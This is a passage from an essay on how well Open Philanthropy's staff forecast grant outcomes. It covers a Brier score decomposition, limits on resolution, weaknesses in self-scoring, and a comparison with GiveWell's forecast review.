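To choose directors well, a funder needs both calibration and what statisticians call resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. If a funder backs ten directors, gives each a 50% chance of success, and sees five succeed, its forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but they didn't distinguish the directors who succeeded from those who failed.

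The Brier score measures both. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting 1 for something that happened and 0 for something that didn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.250. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, which breaks down as follows:

0.217 = 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty)

The uncertainty term is as high as it can be, because about half of the predictions came true. The miscalibration is tiny, but the resolution is only about 15% of its maximum of 0.250. Staff would have achieved roughly the same resolution by sorting their predictions into two equal groups, with 69% of one group and 31% of the other coming true. That's clearly better than tossing a coin and may be respectable for hard questions, but staff who predict this well could still often back the wrong person.

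Even this modest record may not carry over to choosing a director. Nearly half of the predictions covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more, though Prieto found no clear sign that the longer ones were less accurate. Many, including the forecast for CHAI, were about concrete results like hiring and spending, which are little evidence of whether a director has chosen the right subject.

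The scoring had weaknesses too. The person who made a prediction usually scored it, often because nobody else knew the grantee well enough. That person may have wanted the grant to look good. Staff also left many overdue predictions unscored until the grant came up for renewal. If they were slower to score predictions about grants that nobody wanted to renew, the published results would be a little too favorable.

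Few other funders have published anything comparable. The charity evaluator GiveWell made 660 forecasts about its grants between 2021 and 2023 and later reviewed the 198 that had results. It thought its accuracy score was reasonable but still saw a lot of work to do before forecasting became really useful.

A bigger database wouldn't fully solve the problem. Staff make these predictions about grants they expect to make, so the results cover almost only people who got funded. Open Philanthropy could use them to check whether its directors succeed as often as it expects. To learn whether it picks the right people, it would have to record how it ranked the other candidates and follow what they did, even though most of them would never run a center.
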